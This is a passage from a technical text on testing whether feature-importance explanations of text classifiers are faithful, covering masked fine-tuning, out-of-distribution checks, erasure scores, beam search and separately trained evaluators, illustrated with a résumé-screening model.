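Masking "Woman" lowers the score by only 0.08, but replacing it with another word would lower it by 0.4. Masking measures the effect of not knowing a word, so it can understate the importance of a word that is predictable from its context. A lawyer who suspects this can mask the whole line or try a replacement.

Accuracy on complete inputs doesn't show whether a model can do this kind of averaging. Vafa and colleagues trained two small models on strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by whichever digit was in the majority. They included incomplete strings in the training of only one model. Both models did equally well on complete strings. Given only a few digits, the model trained on incomplete strings became less certain about the majority, as it should, but the other did not.

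Flipping a coin to decide whether to hide each word nearly always hides about half of them. In GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), this leaves between 464 and 560 visible 99% of the time, and the chance of leaving fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the full context half the time. In the other half, they drew the number of tokens to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chose which ones.

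Hase and colleagues instead added an incomplete copy of every example to each training batch, keeping 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Their method, counterfactual training, improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. But it hides either nothing or at least half of the text, so the model isn't trained on inputs like a 200-word résumé with one word masked.

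### Masked fine-tuning step by step

Madsen and colleagues closed that gap by varying the share of hidden words continuously. To apply their procedure, the hiring company would start with a pretrained masked language model and a set of labelled résumés, hold some of the résumés back for validation, and then do the following:

1. Divide the training résumés into mini-batches, the small groups of examples from which the model learns in a single step. Leave half of each mini-batch complete.
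2. For every résumé in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, with all rates equally likely. Mask each word with that probability and keep the original label.
3. Update the model on the whole mini-batch, and continue through the data for several epochs, or complete passes.
4. After each epoch, test the model on two copies of the validation résumés, one complete and one with random masks.
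5. When training ends, keep the version of the model that did best on the two copies together.

Leaving half the training examples complete protects the model's ordinary performance. When Madsen and colleagues masked every training example, accuracy on complete inputs fell and training often became unstable. They put both masked and complete examples in every mini-batch because switching between the two kinds between steps can make the model swing back and forth.

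Drawing the masking rate uniformly from 0 to 100% covers the whole range that an erasure test uses. For a 200-word résumé, it makes every number of masked words from 0 to 200 equally likely. Masking each word with a fixed 50% probability would hide between about 82 and 118 words 99% of the time. That would prepare the model badly for the lawyer's test of a single word and for a sufficiency test that hides almost every word.

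The masked validation copy guards against choosing a version of the model that does well on complete résumés but badly on masked ones. Madsen and colleagues found that the choice of validation data made little difference once training included masks. Training on complete examples and using masks only for validation often worked too, perhaps because this selects a version from before the model lost its ability to handle the mask token. They still recommend masking in both places, because only that combination worked well in every case.

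Masking works as a test only for the parts of the input that were masked in training. Many of the researchers' datasets pair two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, and the researchers mask only one of the two. If the hiring model reads a job advertisement along with each résumé, and the company masks only the résumés during training, an auditor can't use this test on words in the advertisement.

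### The cost in accuracy and training time

Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in two sizes, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 classification datasets, using five random seeds for each run. On complete inputs, models fine-tuned with masking performed at least as well as models fine-tuned without it, and better on some tasks, probably because masking discourages overfitting.

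On two synthetic question-answering tasks, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, some runs of the larger model failed to converge, with three of five failing in the worst case. The overall average excludes failed runs, but the results for individual datasets include them. Madsen and colleagues blame the standard training settings, which weren't chosen for synthetic tasks, and expect better settings to help. A company could easily spot such a failure because the model would also do badly on complete validation examples.

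Another weak point is CommitmentBank, a dataset with only 200 training examples. The smaller model's average score there was 65%, with a confidence interval from about 17% to 83%. When results vary that much, five seeds are too few to rule out a substantial drop in performance.

Masked fine-tuning also needed about twice as many epochs. Total running time did not change in these experiments, apparently because every run continued to a preset maximum and the best epoch was chosen afterwards. A company that normally stops training once performance levels off would probably have to train for longer. The extra time is small for models of this size, since the longest run of the smaller model took under seven hours on one graphics processor.

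| Work | Models | Share of words hidden in the incomplete examples | Performance on complete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | BERT-base | 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% | Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets |
| Vafa and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Almost any share, all equally likely | Prediction of held-out text did not get worse |
| Madsen and colleagues | RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | Any share from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No overall loss on 16 datasets |

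In all three experiments, about half of the training examples were complete. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show why only counterfactual training lowered accuracy, but its heavier masking may have contributed.

Masked training could also change which words a model relies on. If training sometimes hides "Woman" and leaves "sorority" visible, the model benefits from learning to use either. It may then depend less on any single word than a plain model would, so masking one word would change its score less. Consistent with this, Hase and colleagues found that when they searched at random for sets of important words, the best sets had comprehensiveness up to 24 points lower in models with counterfactual training.

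They attribute the difference to the ordinary models, whose erratic responses make it easy to find words whose removal sends confidence towards zero. That is plausible, but better use of backup words would also lower comprehensiveness. The audit is valid either way, because the auditor tests the same model that the company uses, but the auditor has more reason to mask related words together.

### Checking the response to a blank input

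If the auditor masks every word of a résumé, only its length is left, so the model can usually do no better than predict the most common outcome. If the company rejected 70% of the applicants in its data, always predicting "reject" would be right 70% of the time, and a model that handles blank résumés properly should do at least as well. Madsen and colleagues call this accuracy the class-majority baseline. Models with masked fine-tuning reached it, but models with plain fine-tuning fell below it, a clear sign that they were responding arbitrarily to the masks.

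This check is easy to run and interpret, but it tests the model only on fully masked text. A model could output "reject" for every blank résumé and still behave erratically when a résumé is missing 20 words. The baseline is also easier to reach on the 11 datasets that pair two texts, because only one text is masked and the model can still use the other.

### Checking the model's activations

Partly masked inputs have no such baseline. Nobody knows how accurate a hiring model should be when 30% of the words are missing, since that depends on how much information those words carried. Madsen and colleagues therefore compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on partly masked inputs with its activations on inputs of the kind it trained on.

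They use a test called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher, which Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, developed for image networks. It works with p-values. Here, a p-value is the probability of seeing something at least as unusual as this input if the input came from the same distribution as the validation data. The steps for text are:

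1. Run the model on validation examples with the same random masking as in training. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every word. For each place in that list, record the largest value across all the words.
2. Run the model on the input to be tested and record the same maximums. Compare each one with its validation values to get a p-value, which is small if the maximum is unusually high or unusually low.
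3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and compare the result with the validation results for that layer. This gives one p-value per layer.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, and compare with the validation examples again. This gives one p-value for the whole input.

The formulas for combining $N$ p-values are

$$\text{Simes}=\min_i \frac{N}{i}\,q_{(i)} \qquad\qquad \text{Fisher}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i$$

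where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of them. Simes's method is good at noticing a few very unusual values among many ordinary ones. If a layer had four p-values of 0.01, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the result would be 0.04, which comes entirely from the first. Fisher's method is better at adding up mild evidence. Three layers with p-values of 0.1 give a total of 13.8, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the layers were independent. Layers of a real network are not independent, so MaSF compares the total with the totals for validation examples instead of relying on that calculation.

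Haroush and colleagues found that combining evidence from all the layers improved detection by 50% on average over versions that used a single layer.

The auditor has to run MaSF on inputs masked according to each explanation under test, because those inputs could be out of distribution even for a model that handles random masking well. Training masks words at random, but in the audit the masked words depend on the explanation. One importance measure might remove all the adjectives, and another might remove a single long passage. Random masking could produce either pattern, but a 200-word résumé has $2^{200}$ possible patterns and training covers a tiny fraction of them.

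Madsen and colleagues masked test inputs in steps of 10%, in the order given by each importance measure, and ran MaSF at every step. They combined the p-values for each dataset's inputs using Simes's method and treated a combined value below 5% as out-of-distribution. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The contrast was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, possibly because its small training set gave the model fine-tuned without masking less opportunity to forget the mask token. With the smaller RoBERTa, the test took about two hours for all 16 datasets, excluding the time needed to compute the explanations.

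MaSF tests the assumption that masked inputs are in-distribution, so a pass means only that there was too little evidence to reject that assumption, not that it is true. Haroush and colleagues prove that when the validation data are independent of the training data, the test wrongly rejects in-distribution inputs no more often than the chosen rate. The guarantee does not cover how often out-of-distribution inputs pass, which would worry an auditor more.

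Two features of the procedure make this mistake more likely. First, the validation examples range from complete to blank, so activations that would be odd for a lightly masked résumé may look ordinary among them. Second, Simes's method adjusts for the number of inputs. In a dataset of 1,000 masked résumés, a single résumé would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less to make the whole dataset fail. A pass for the dataset is therefore weak reassurance about any one applicant, so the lawyer should ask for the p-value of her own masked résumé.

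MaSF also gives false alarms. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, it rejected fully masked inputs even after masked fine-tuning, although the model's accuracy on them was as expected. This is probably because the masking rate is spread evenly, so almost no validation examples are fully masked and the test has little to compare with. For fully masked inputs, the class-majority baseline is a better check. MaSF doesn't measure accuracy, so Madsen and colleagues recommend interpreting the two checks together.

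Neither check can show how much masked fine-tuning improves the explanations themselves. Scoring the same importance measures on a plain model and on one with masked fine-tuning wouldn't show this either, because the plain model's scores would depend on its arbitrary responses to masks. Madsen and colleagues argue from theory that measures which mask words should benefit, since the fine-tuned model has been trained on masked inputs. They also compare their scores with those from Recursive ROAR, but call the comparison imperfect because ROAR retrains the model and can leak the label.

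### Extending the method to models that generate text

RoBERTa dates from 2019 and suits tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "reject" or "accept". Chatbots use causal language models, which predict each word from the words before it. These models normally have no mask token, so they have no existing ability to handle masked inputs that fine-tuning could preserve. Madsen and colleagues therefore expect masking support to be harder to add to causal models, and left it for future work.

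GPT-2 is a causal model, however, and Vafa and colleagues had already trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to handle missing words. They made the attention mechanism skip the hidden words, so they needed no mask token. Fine-tuning took 15 hours on one graphics processor and stopped the model from repeating "the". Its predictions on complete text also improved slightly, though they think this was because the test text resembled the fine-tuning text. They did not run a test like MaSF, so their evidence that the model handles arbitrary gaps is weaker than the evidence for RoBERTa.

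A modern chatbot raises two further problems. The first is that it does many tasks, whereas a hiring classifier does only one. A chatbot might summarise the résumé, rank it against others or draft a rejection letter, and training it to handle missing inputs in one kind of prompt may not teach it to handle them in another.

A causal model also takes its own earlier output as input. Suppose the lawyer masks "Woman" in the résumé, but the model has already written "ran a women's chess club" in its notes. The information is still available when the model makes its decision, so the auditor has to mask the notes too, or have the model generate them again from the masked résumé. Vafa and colleagues faced the same issue in machine translation and trained their model with words missing from both the source text and the translation so far.

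*CASE* (2026) deliberately hides part of a question from Llama-3.1-8B, an open causal model, so that the final answer relies more on the model's written reasoning. On a set of true-or-false questions, hiding between 60% and 80% of the question gave the best balance between accuracy and faithfulness. Hiding all of it lowered accuracy, since the model might no longer have enough information to identify the claim it was judging. The experiment does not establish that Llama's response to a hidden word shows how important that word was.

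Madsen and colleagues suggest several ways to make causal language models handle missing inputs properly. Developers could add a mask token and hide random words in the input while still training the model to generate text, either during fine-tuning or in an extra round of pretraining. Another option, which requires no training, is to tell a chatbot in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted. This depends on the chatbot interpreting the redaction correctly, and the auditor would still have to check that its responses make sense.

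For classification, developers can also convert a causal model into a masked one, which Madsen and colleagues describe as fairly straightforward. A company that only needs to accept or reject résumés could convert its model this way or start with a masked one, then use the procedure that already works for masked models.

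## Scoring explanations and searching for better ones

Once a hiring model can handle masked words, an auditor can score explanations on that model without retraining it. Madsen and colleagues scored nine importance measures this way on RoBERTa models they had prepared with masked fine-tuning. Scoring takes little enough computation that a computer can also search for the explanation with the best score. However, an explanation found this way may do well on the test and be useful for little else.

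### The scoring loop

To score an importance measure, the auditor takes a set of test résumés with known outcomes and follows the procedure of Recursive ROAR, minus the retraining:

1. Rank the words in each résumé with the importance measure.
2. Mask the top 10%.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the masked résumés, and run MaSF to look for signs that they are out of distribution.
4. Rank the remaining words again, using the masked résumés as the new inputs, and mask another 10% of the original words. Continue until no words are visible.
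5. Run the whole loop again with random rankings.

As in Recursive ROAR, the further accuracy falls below the random curve, the more faithful the measure.

Re-ranking the remaining words as words are masked handles redundant information, even without retraining. In the earlier hiring example, leave-one-out (occlusion of one word at a time) gives the employment gap 0.3 but gives "Woman" and "sorority" 0, because either word alone is enough to keep the score unchanged. An auditor who kept that ranking throughout might mask "Woman" early and "sorority" last, so most of the score would remain until the end. With re-ranking, the importance of "sorority" rises to 0.4 once "Woman" is masked, so it is among the next words masked.

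With the smaller RoBERTa, one run of the loop over all 16 datasets took 38 minutes, excluding the time to compute the importance measures. The loop also works on a single résumé if the auditor tracks the rejection score instead of accuracy, but one résumé can't show whether an importance measure is reliable in general.

### From two curves to one number

Madsen and colleagues report both RACU, the relative score introduced with Recursive ROAR, and its numerator, the plain area between the curves (ACU). Suppose an auditor masks résumés in steps of 25% and gets these accuracies:

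| Share of words masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 92 | 85 | 75 | 63 | 50 |
| Masking by the explanation | 92 | 70 | 58 | 52 | 50 |
| Gap | 0 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 0 |

The gaps at both ends are zero, so the area is $0.25\times(15+17+11)=10.75$ points. RACU divides this by the area for an ideal explanation, for which accuracy drops immediately to 50, its level when everything is masked. The gaps between random masking and this ideal are 42, 35, 25, 13 and 0, so the ideal area is $0.25\times(21+35+25+13)=23.5$. The explanation's RACU is therefore $10.75/23.5$, or about 46%.

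The formula sets the ideal accuracy at 50 even at 0% masking, when every word is still visible and no explanation could have lowered accuracy. In this example, an explanation that lowered accuracy to 50 at the first step and kept it there would therefore score only 78%. Smaller masking steps reduce this shortfall.

### Nine importance measures compared

Four of the nine measures are signed and absolute versions of two methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Two others measure the size of each word's gradient, one with the L1 norm and one with the L2 norm. Two more are signed and absolute versions of leave-one-out. The ninth is beam search, which Zhou and Shah (2022) proposed in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and which searches directly for the masking order that gives the best score.

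A signed measure separates words that support an answer from words that count against it, while an absolute measure records only the size of each word's effect. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory." If the model classifies this review as positive, a good signed measure ranks "innovative" highest and "cursory" lowest, while an absolute measure might rank both near the top.

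Madsen and colleagues' results for the smaller RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs, include SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2, a synthetic task with questions about short stories:

| Importance measure | SST2, ACU | SST2, RACU | bAbI-2, ACU | bAbI-2, RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3% | 41.1 | 139.2% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3% | 40.2 | 136.0% |
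| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 105.6% | 40.3 | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 54.9% | 28.5 | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3% | 29.1 | 98.3% |
| Gradient, L2 | 12.2 | 40.4% | 28.5 | 96.3% |
| Gradient, L1 | 12.1 | 40.3% | 28.5 | 96.3% |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 23.5% | 27.3 | 92.0% |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −12.2% | 19.7 | 65.7% |

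Scores above 100% result from the difference between signed and absolute measures. Masking "innovative" and leaving "cursory" can push the model to the opposite answer instead of only making it uncertain about the review. Accuracy can then fall below the level for fully masked text, which RACU treats as the lowest possible. If a signed measure had produced accuracies of 92, 20, 10, 15 and 50 in the worked example, the area would be 44.5 points and RACU would be 189%.

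For signed measures, RACU isn't a scale from 0 to 100%. Madsen and colleagues report it anyway because ACU depends on the model's accuracy, so it is unsuitable for comparing models. They leave readers to decide whether comparing signed and absolute measures is fair. A signed measure suits the rejected applicant better because she wants to know which words counted against her, and an absolute measure would also include words that helped.

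The choice of measure matters a lot on SST2. Signed input times gradient did worse than random masking, which Madsen and colleagues found surprising because integrated gradients is closely related and did much better. On bAbI-2, the three best measures are within a point of each other and their confidence intervals overlap. Even the absolute measures scored over 90% on bAbI-2, which suggests that a few words decide the answer and most measures can find them.

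Beam search and leave-one-out were the most faithful measures overall. They benefit from the model's training on masked inputs, but also from masking words just as the test does. Zhou and Shah prove an extreme case of this second advantage for two other tests, where no importance measure can beat leave-one-out because it computes exactly what the tests measure. One test checks whether removing the top word changes the decision, and the other checks whether the importance scores rank words in the same order as the effects of removing them one at a time.

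Most gradient-based explanations score higher than they did under Recursive ROAR. For absolute integrated gradients, RACU is 45.3% against 32.9% on SST2, and 98.3% against 42.0% on bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues suspect that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, because earlier work on images found that gradients behave better in robust models. But Recursive ROAR leaks labels and retrains the model, so the comparison can't show whether the scores are higher because the explanations are better or because the test is.

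### Searching for the best masking order

Researchers usually invent an importance measure from an idea of what importance means and then score it. Zhou and Shah point out that this is a roundabout way to get a good score. An erasure score depends only on the model, the input and the ranking, so a computer can search for the ranking that maximises it. They call this property solvability.

They chose to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. To apply these tests to a whole ranking, they average over every possible cut-off:

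$$\text{COMP}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus l})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of words and $x^{\setminus l}$ is the input without its $l$ top-ranked words. Sufficiency has the same form, but with only the top $l$ words present. Their test sentences had 19 words on average, and 19 words have about $10^{17}$ possible orders, too many to try. Beam search keeps a short list of promising partial rankings instead:

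1. Try each word in first place, and keep the $B$ choices with the best score so far. $B$ is the beam width.
2. Extend each of these with every remaining word in second place, and again keep the best $B$.
3. Continue until every word has a place, and return the ranking with the highest total.

This works because the score is a sum, and each term in the sum depends only on the words that already have a place.

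With an ordinary RoBERTa sentiment model and a beam width of 100, the search reached a score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.578 for SHAP. It took 4.4 seconds, slightly less than LIME. With a beam width of 1, the search picks the best next word each time, and it still scored 0.697 in under half a second.

Zhou and Shah deleted words from the inputs of a model that wasn't trained for gaps, and set that problem aside as a separate question. The problem is serious for a search, which tries thousands of incomplete sentences and keeps those that change the output most, so it will tend to find whichever gaps the model handles badly. Masked fine-tuning makes that less likely, so Madsen and colleagues combine it with a search. They describe the resulting model as indirectly explainable, since anyone can search for an explanation that scores well on it.

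The number of model runs that beam search needs grows with the square of the text's length. For a 200-word résumé and a beam width of 10, it needs up to about 200,000 runs, although some are duplicates because words masked in a different order can form the same set. Leave-one-out with re-ranking at every 10% needs about 1,100. Madsen and colleagues took nearly 21 hours to run beam search on 1,000 test examples from bAbI-2, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, and they judged beam search infeasible on the four datasets with long texts. This much computation is easier to justify for one contested rejection than for a whole dataset.

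Beam search takes more computation than leave-one-out but doesn't always score better. On BoolQ, leave-one-out had an ACU of 26.3 and beam search 21.2. Leave-one-out was also slightly ahead on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, but the confidence intervals overlap. Madsen and colleagues explain that beam search is only guaranteed to find the best order if the beam is unlimited.

In the hiring example, a narrow beam can miss two words that matter only as a pair. After the search masks the employment gap, no other single word changes the score, so it has to keep ten of the remaining words arbitrarily. If neither "Woman" nor "sorority" is among them, the search can take many more steps to find the pair. The search also maximises the average fall in the model's score, while the scoring loop measures performance on the task. A ranking can lower the score a lot without changing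 many answers, which may be another reason beam search sometimes loses.

### Does optimising the score ruin it?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. Erasure scores are vulnerable to this because a developer could alter the model to make its explanations score well, or tune the explanations themselves.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much a developer can raise explanations' scores by altering the model. They added a component that recognises the test's incomplete inputs, which are easy to tell apart from complete ones, and changes the model's confidence only on those. The predictions and explanations for complete film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score of random explanations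 rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the methods they tried, achieved on the unaltered model.

Masked fine-tuning would not stop a developer from doing this, because a mask token is at least as easy to recognise as a missing word. MaSF examines the network's activations, so it could miss a component that changes the output afterwards. The random baseline in the scoring loop gives some protection. If an altered model lost confidence on every masked résumé, its accuracy would also fall under random masking, and the area between the curves would not grow. To get a better score, the added component would have to tell words masked by a particular explanation method from words masked at random, which is harder, though a determined developer might manage it.

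Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test proposed by Jethani and colleagues in 2021 that uses a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked inputs. An explanation passes if the evaluator can predict the correct label from the explanation's words nearly as accurately as the original model can from the full text. Hsia and colleagues chose words typical of whatever label the original model had predicted, using no other information about that model. With ten words per film review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model, which was close enough to pass.

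These explanations could not reveal how the model reached its prediction, because the researchers built them from the prediction alone. Training on masked inputs therefore isn't enough to make a test sound if the test judges explanations with a model other than the deployed one. Masking the same words in the deployed model's input would at least show whether they affect its output.

Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and EVAL-X are unsuitable as benchmarks because scores on them can improve without real progress. They argue that optimising a good benchmark should produce real progress, as it did in image recognition. They don't regard optimising a benchmark within its rules as cheating, since benchmarks exist to encourage it.

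This is a strong argument against ranking models from competing developers by their faithfulness scores. It is weaker against beam search, which leaves the model alone. Zhou and Shah tested whether their optimised rankings satisfied only the score they were optimising, by trying them on four other metrics:

- Removing the top-ranked word changed the decision in 25.0% of sentences, against 26.4% for leave-one-out, which is the best possible on this test.
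- Changing the decision took 25.2% of the words on average, the best result of any method. LIME needed 28.1%.
- The correlation between the ranking and the effects of removing single words was 0.44, behind leave-one-out and LIME.
- The fourth metric checks whether the model's score rises steadily as words return in order of importance, most important last. Random rankings did best on it, and Zhou and Shah concluded that the metric itself was flawed.

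They also shuffled the rankings to test whether the search had exploited unusual responses to particular combinations of missing words. If it had, small changes in the order should have ruined the scores. The optimised rankings' scores fell slightly faster than the others' on two metrics, but they remained the best on both even after heavy shuffling.

The results are reassuring for this model, a sentiment classifier that reads short sentences. However, all four extra metrics, like the optimised score, are computed by removing words, so a ranking that exploited the model's reaction to missing words might do well on all of them.

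### Holding back a second test

An auditor can guard against tuned explanations by keeping one score out of the search. The producer optimises a different score, and the auditor then checks the result with the withheld one.

The held-back test should check the same claim in a different way, because tests of different claims can legitimately disagree. If the company searched for words to mask, the auditor could replace those words with ordinary alternatives and see whether the score still falls. Exploiting the mask token during the search would not help on this test, and an added component would be less able to recognise the altered résumé as a test.

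Agreement between two importance measures is poor evidence that either is faithful. Researchers have relied on it, reasoning that two measures are unlikely to agree by chance. Madsen and colleagues object that this assumes the measures are faithful to begin with, and that two unfaithful measures with the same bias would also agree.

### Planting an answer

A different remedy is to create a case where the right answer is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues plant shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers, so that certain words reveal the label. They train a model on this data and check whether importance measures rank the planted words highest. Versions of these measures that other researchers had dismissed sometimes did better than the versions those researchers recommended.

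Zhou and Shah used the same approach to test beam search. They gave film reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could help the model predict them, and then added clues to the label. In one version they added a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", depending on the label. In another they added a whole sentence, and in a third they changed small words throughout the text, such as changing every article to "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

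Their main measure was precision, which for a text with five planted words is the share of them in the explanation's top five. Beam search, leave-one-out and LIME found single added words every time. When small words were changed for both labels, SHAP had the best precision at 0.65, compared with 0.60 for beam search and 0.27 for random rankings. Optimising the erasure score therefore produced explanations that were about as good as the others at finding planted words, but not generally better.

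A producer can't search for the ranking with the best precision while the tester keeps the planted words secret, because calculating precision requires knowing those words. Zhou and Shah compare this to ordinary accuracy tests, where the model doesn't have access to the correct labels.

A planted answer can be slightly wrong. If the added sentence is "A total waste of time", the model may need only the word "waste", and an explanation that lists only that word would be right but score badly. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, avoided this by penalising only rankings they could prove wrong. They used a model in which one part selects words from a review and another predicts a rating from those words alone, so any word left out should have had no effect on the rating.

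But the selection can carry a hidden message, like the commas and full stops in the earlier example. The first part might pick "very" only when the review contains "very good", so that "good" affects the rating without being selected. To rule this out, Camburu and colleagues ran the model again on only the selected words and kept the reviews where it selected all of them again. They proved that no hidden message is possible in those cases. They also required at least one selected word whose removal clearly changed the rating. An explanation that ranks an irrelevant word above such a word is definitely wrong, and in some cases the methods they tested ranked an irrelevant word first.

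In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explanation methods on models that add up separate functions, each using only a few features. Each function's true contribution is its value, so the explanations can be checked against known answers. On the COMPAS data, with one type of additive model, LIME's contributions had an error of 0.78, on a scale where 0 means the right proportions and 1 means no relation to them. SHAP's error rounded to zero. Across 2,000 artificial models, every method became less accurate as the number of features and the interactions between them increased.

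SHAP's linearity property gives it an advantage in this test. The poor results with interactions matter more to an auditor, because large neural networks contain many interactions.

All these tests evaluate an explanation method on a specially prepared model, and Bastings and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. A company could test the method on a model closer to its real one by training a copy of its hiring model on résumés with a planted shortcut, such as the name of an invented club. If the method fails to find the club, the company has good reason not to trust it on the real model. Even if the method finds the club, the auditor still has to test the explanation of the applicant's own rejection.

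A ranking of the words in a text can't include a word that isn't there, and no search can overcome this limit. In some of Zhou and Shah's experiments with planted words, only one label had an added word or sentence, so the model could recognise the other label by its absence. They had to leave examples with the other label out of the scoring. The clerk's job that required applicants to mention floor-buffing is a real case of the same problem. No ranking of the words in a rejected application would have revealed the requirement, but adding "floor-buffing" and running the model again would have.

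## Training a model so that a chosen explanation method is accurate

Masked fine-tuning gives an auditor a fair way to test explanations of a hiring model, but someone still has to find a good explanation, which can take a lot of computation. The company could instead choose an explanation method in advance and train the model until that method explains it accurately. But training only rewards a high score on a proxy for accuracy, and a network can sometimes get that score even when the explanations are uninformative.

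### How a selector can pass on the answer

Chen and colleagues introduced L2X in 2018, and Yoon and colleagues followed with INVASE in 2019. Both methods train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and keeps a few features, and a predictor has to give the right answer from those features alone. After training, the selector explains any new input in a single run. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared objective as

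$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x_s)-\lambda R(s)\right]$$

where $q_\beta$ is the selector, $s$ is the set of features it keeps, $x_s$ is the input with everything else masked, and $p_\theta$ is the predictor. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of features kept, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. INVASE uses a penalty of this kind, while L2X fixes the number of features beforehand.

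A high score means only that the kept features were enough for a predictor trained alongside this particular selector. Those features may not support the answer, because the two networks can develop a code, like the commas and full stops in the résumé example.

Suppose a model must label chest X-rays "enlarged heart" or "normal", and the selector may keep only one pixel for the predictor. The selector can classify the whole image, then keep the top-left pixel if the heart is enlarged and the top-right pixel if it is normal. Both corners are black in every X-ray, so the predictor learns to infer the label from the pixel's position instead of its value. If the selector is right about 95% of patients, the predictor will be too, even though the explanation for each patient is just a black pixel in a corner.

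A penalty on the number of selected features encourages the explainer to signal the label through its choice of features. If each selected pixel adds $\lambda$ to the loss, outlining the heart might take 40 pixels and add $40\lambda$, while signaling the label by the position of a single pixel adds only $\lambda$. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty never keeps more than one feature.

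The problem also occurred in practice. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping one pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model given whole images. ROAR would not detect the code, because a network retrained on the masked images would also learn it.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Consider a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. It relies on a heart scan if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, and on a chest X-ray otherwise. The selector can use the troponin result to choose whether to pass only the scan or only the X-ray to the predictor. The predictor can then apply the right rule based on which one it receives, so troponin never appears in an explanation although it affects every prediction.

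### Training the evaluator separately

Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. The choice of visible features is then unrelated to the label, so the predictor can't learn to infer the label from that choice. Their EVAL-X uses such a predictor to score the selections of an existing method, and their REAL-X trains a new selector to do well with one.

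They also built BASE-X, which copies REAL-X's optimisation but trains the two networks jointly, to check that any improvement came from the separation. The results for MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, the evaluator was right between 51.7% and 54.0% of the time on selections from the three jointly trained methods, although those methods' own predictors were right at least 73% of the time.

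The evaluator's training images almost always have about half their pixels visible, so an image with one visible pixel is out of distribution, which may partly explain L2X's 11.4%. However, Jethani and colleagues got similar results from EVAL-X and from models trained separately for each subset of features. Even if 11.4% is too low, a single pixel could not plausibly identify ten digits 96% of the time.

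REAL-X was also better at finding features like troponin. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature decided which of the others determined the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. However, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best. This is good evidence that the regions were medically informative, but a radiologist can't tell whether a network used them.

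Separate training rules out arbitrary codes, but a selector can still choose an answer first and then keep real evidence that supports it, which is how Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X. If the hiring company deploys REAL-X's predictor, it will judge applicants on the selected words alone, which may reduce accuracy. On MNIST, the predictor's accuracy was four points below that of the model with whole images, partly because the researchers chose the sparsest selections that kept the gap within 5%. If the company keeps its old model for decisions, REAL-X's explanations will describe a different model from the one judging applicants.

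### Learning to estimate Shapley values

The explainer can also learn to imitate a calculation that someone could carry out more slowly. An example is the Shapley value, the quantity from game theory that SHAP estimates. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the features in $S$ are visible, and let $d$ be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

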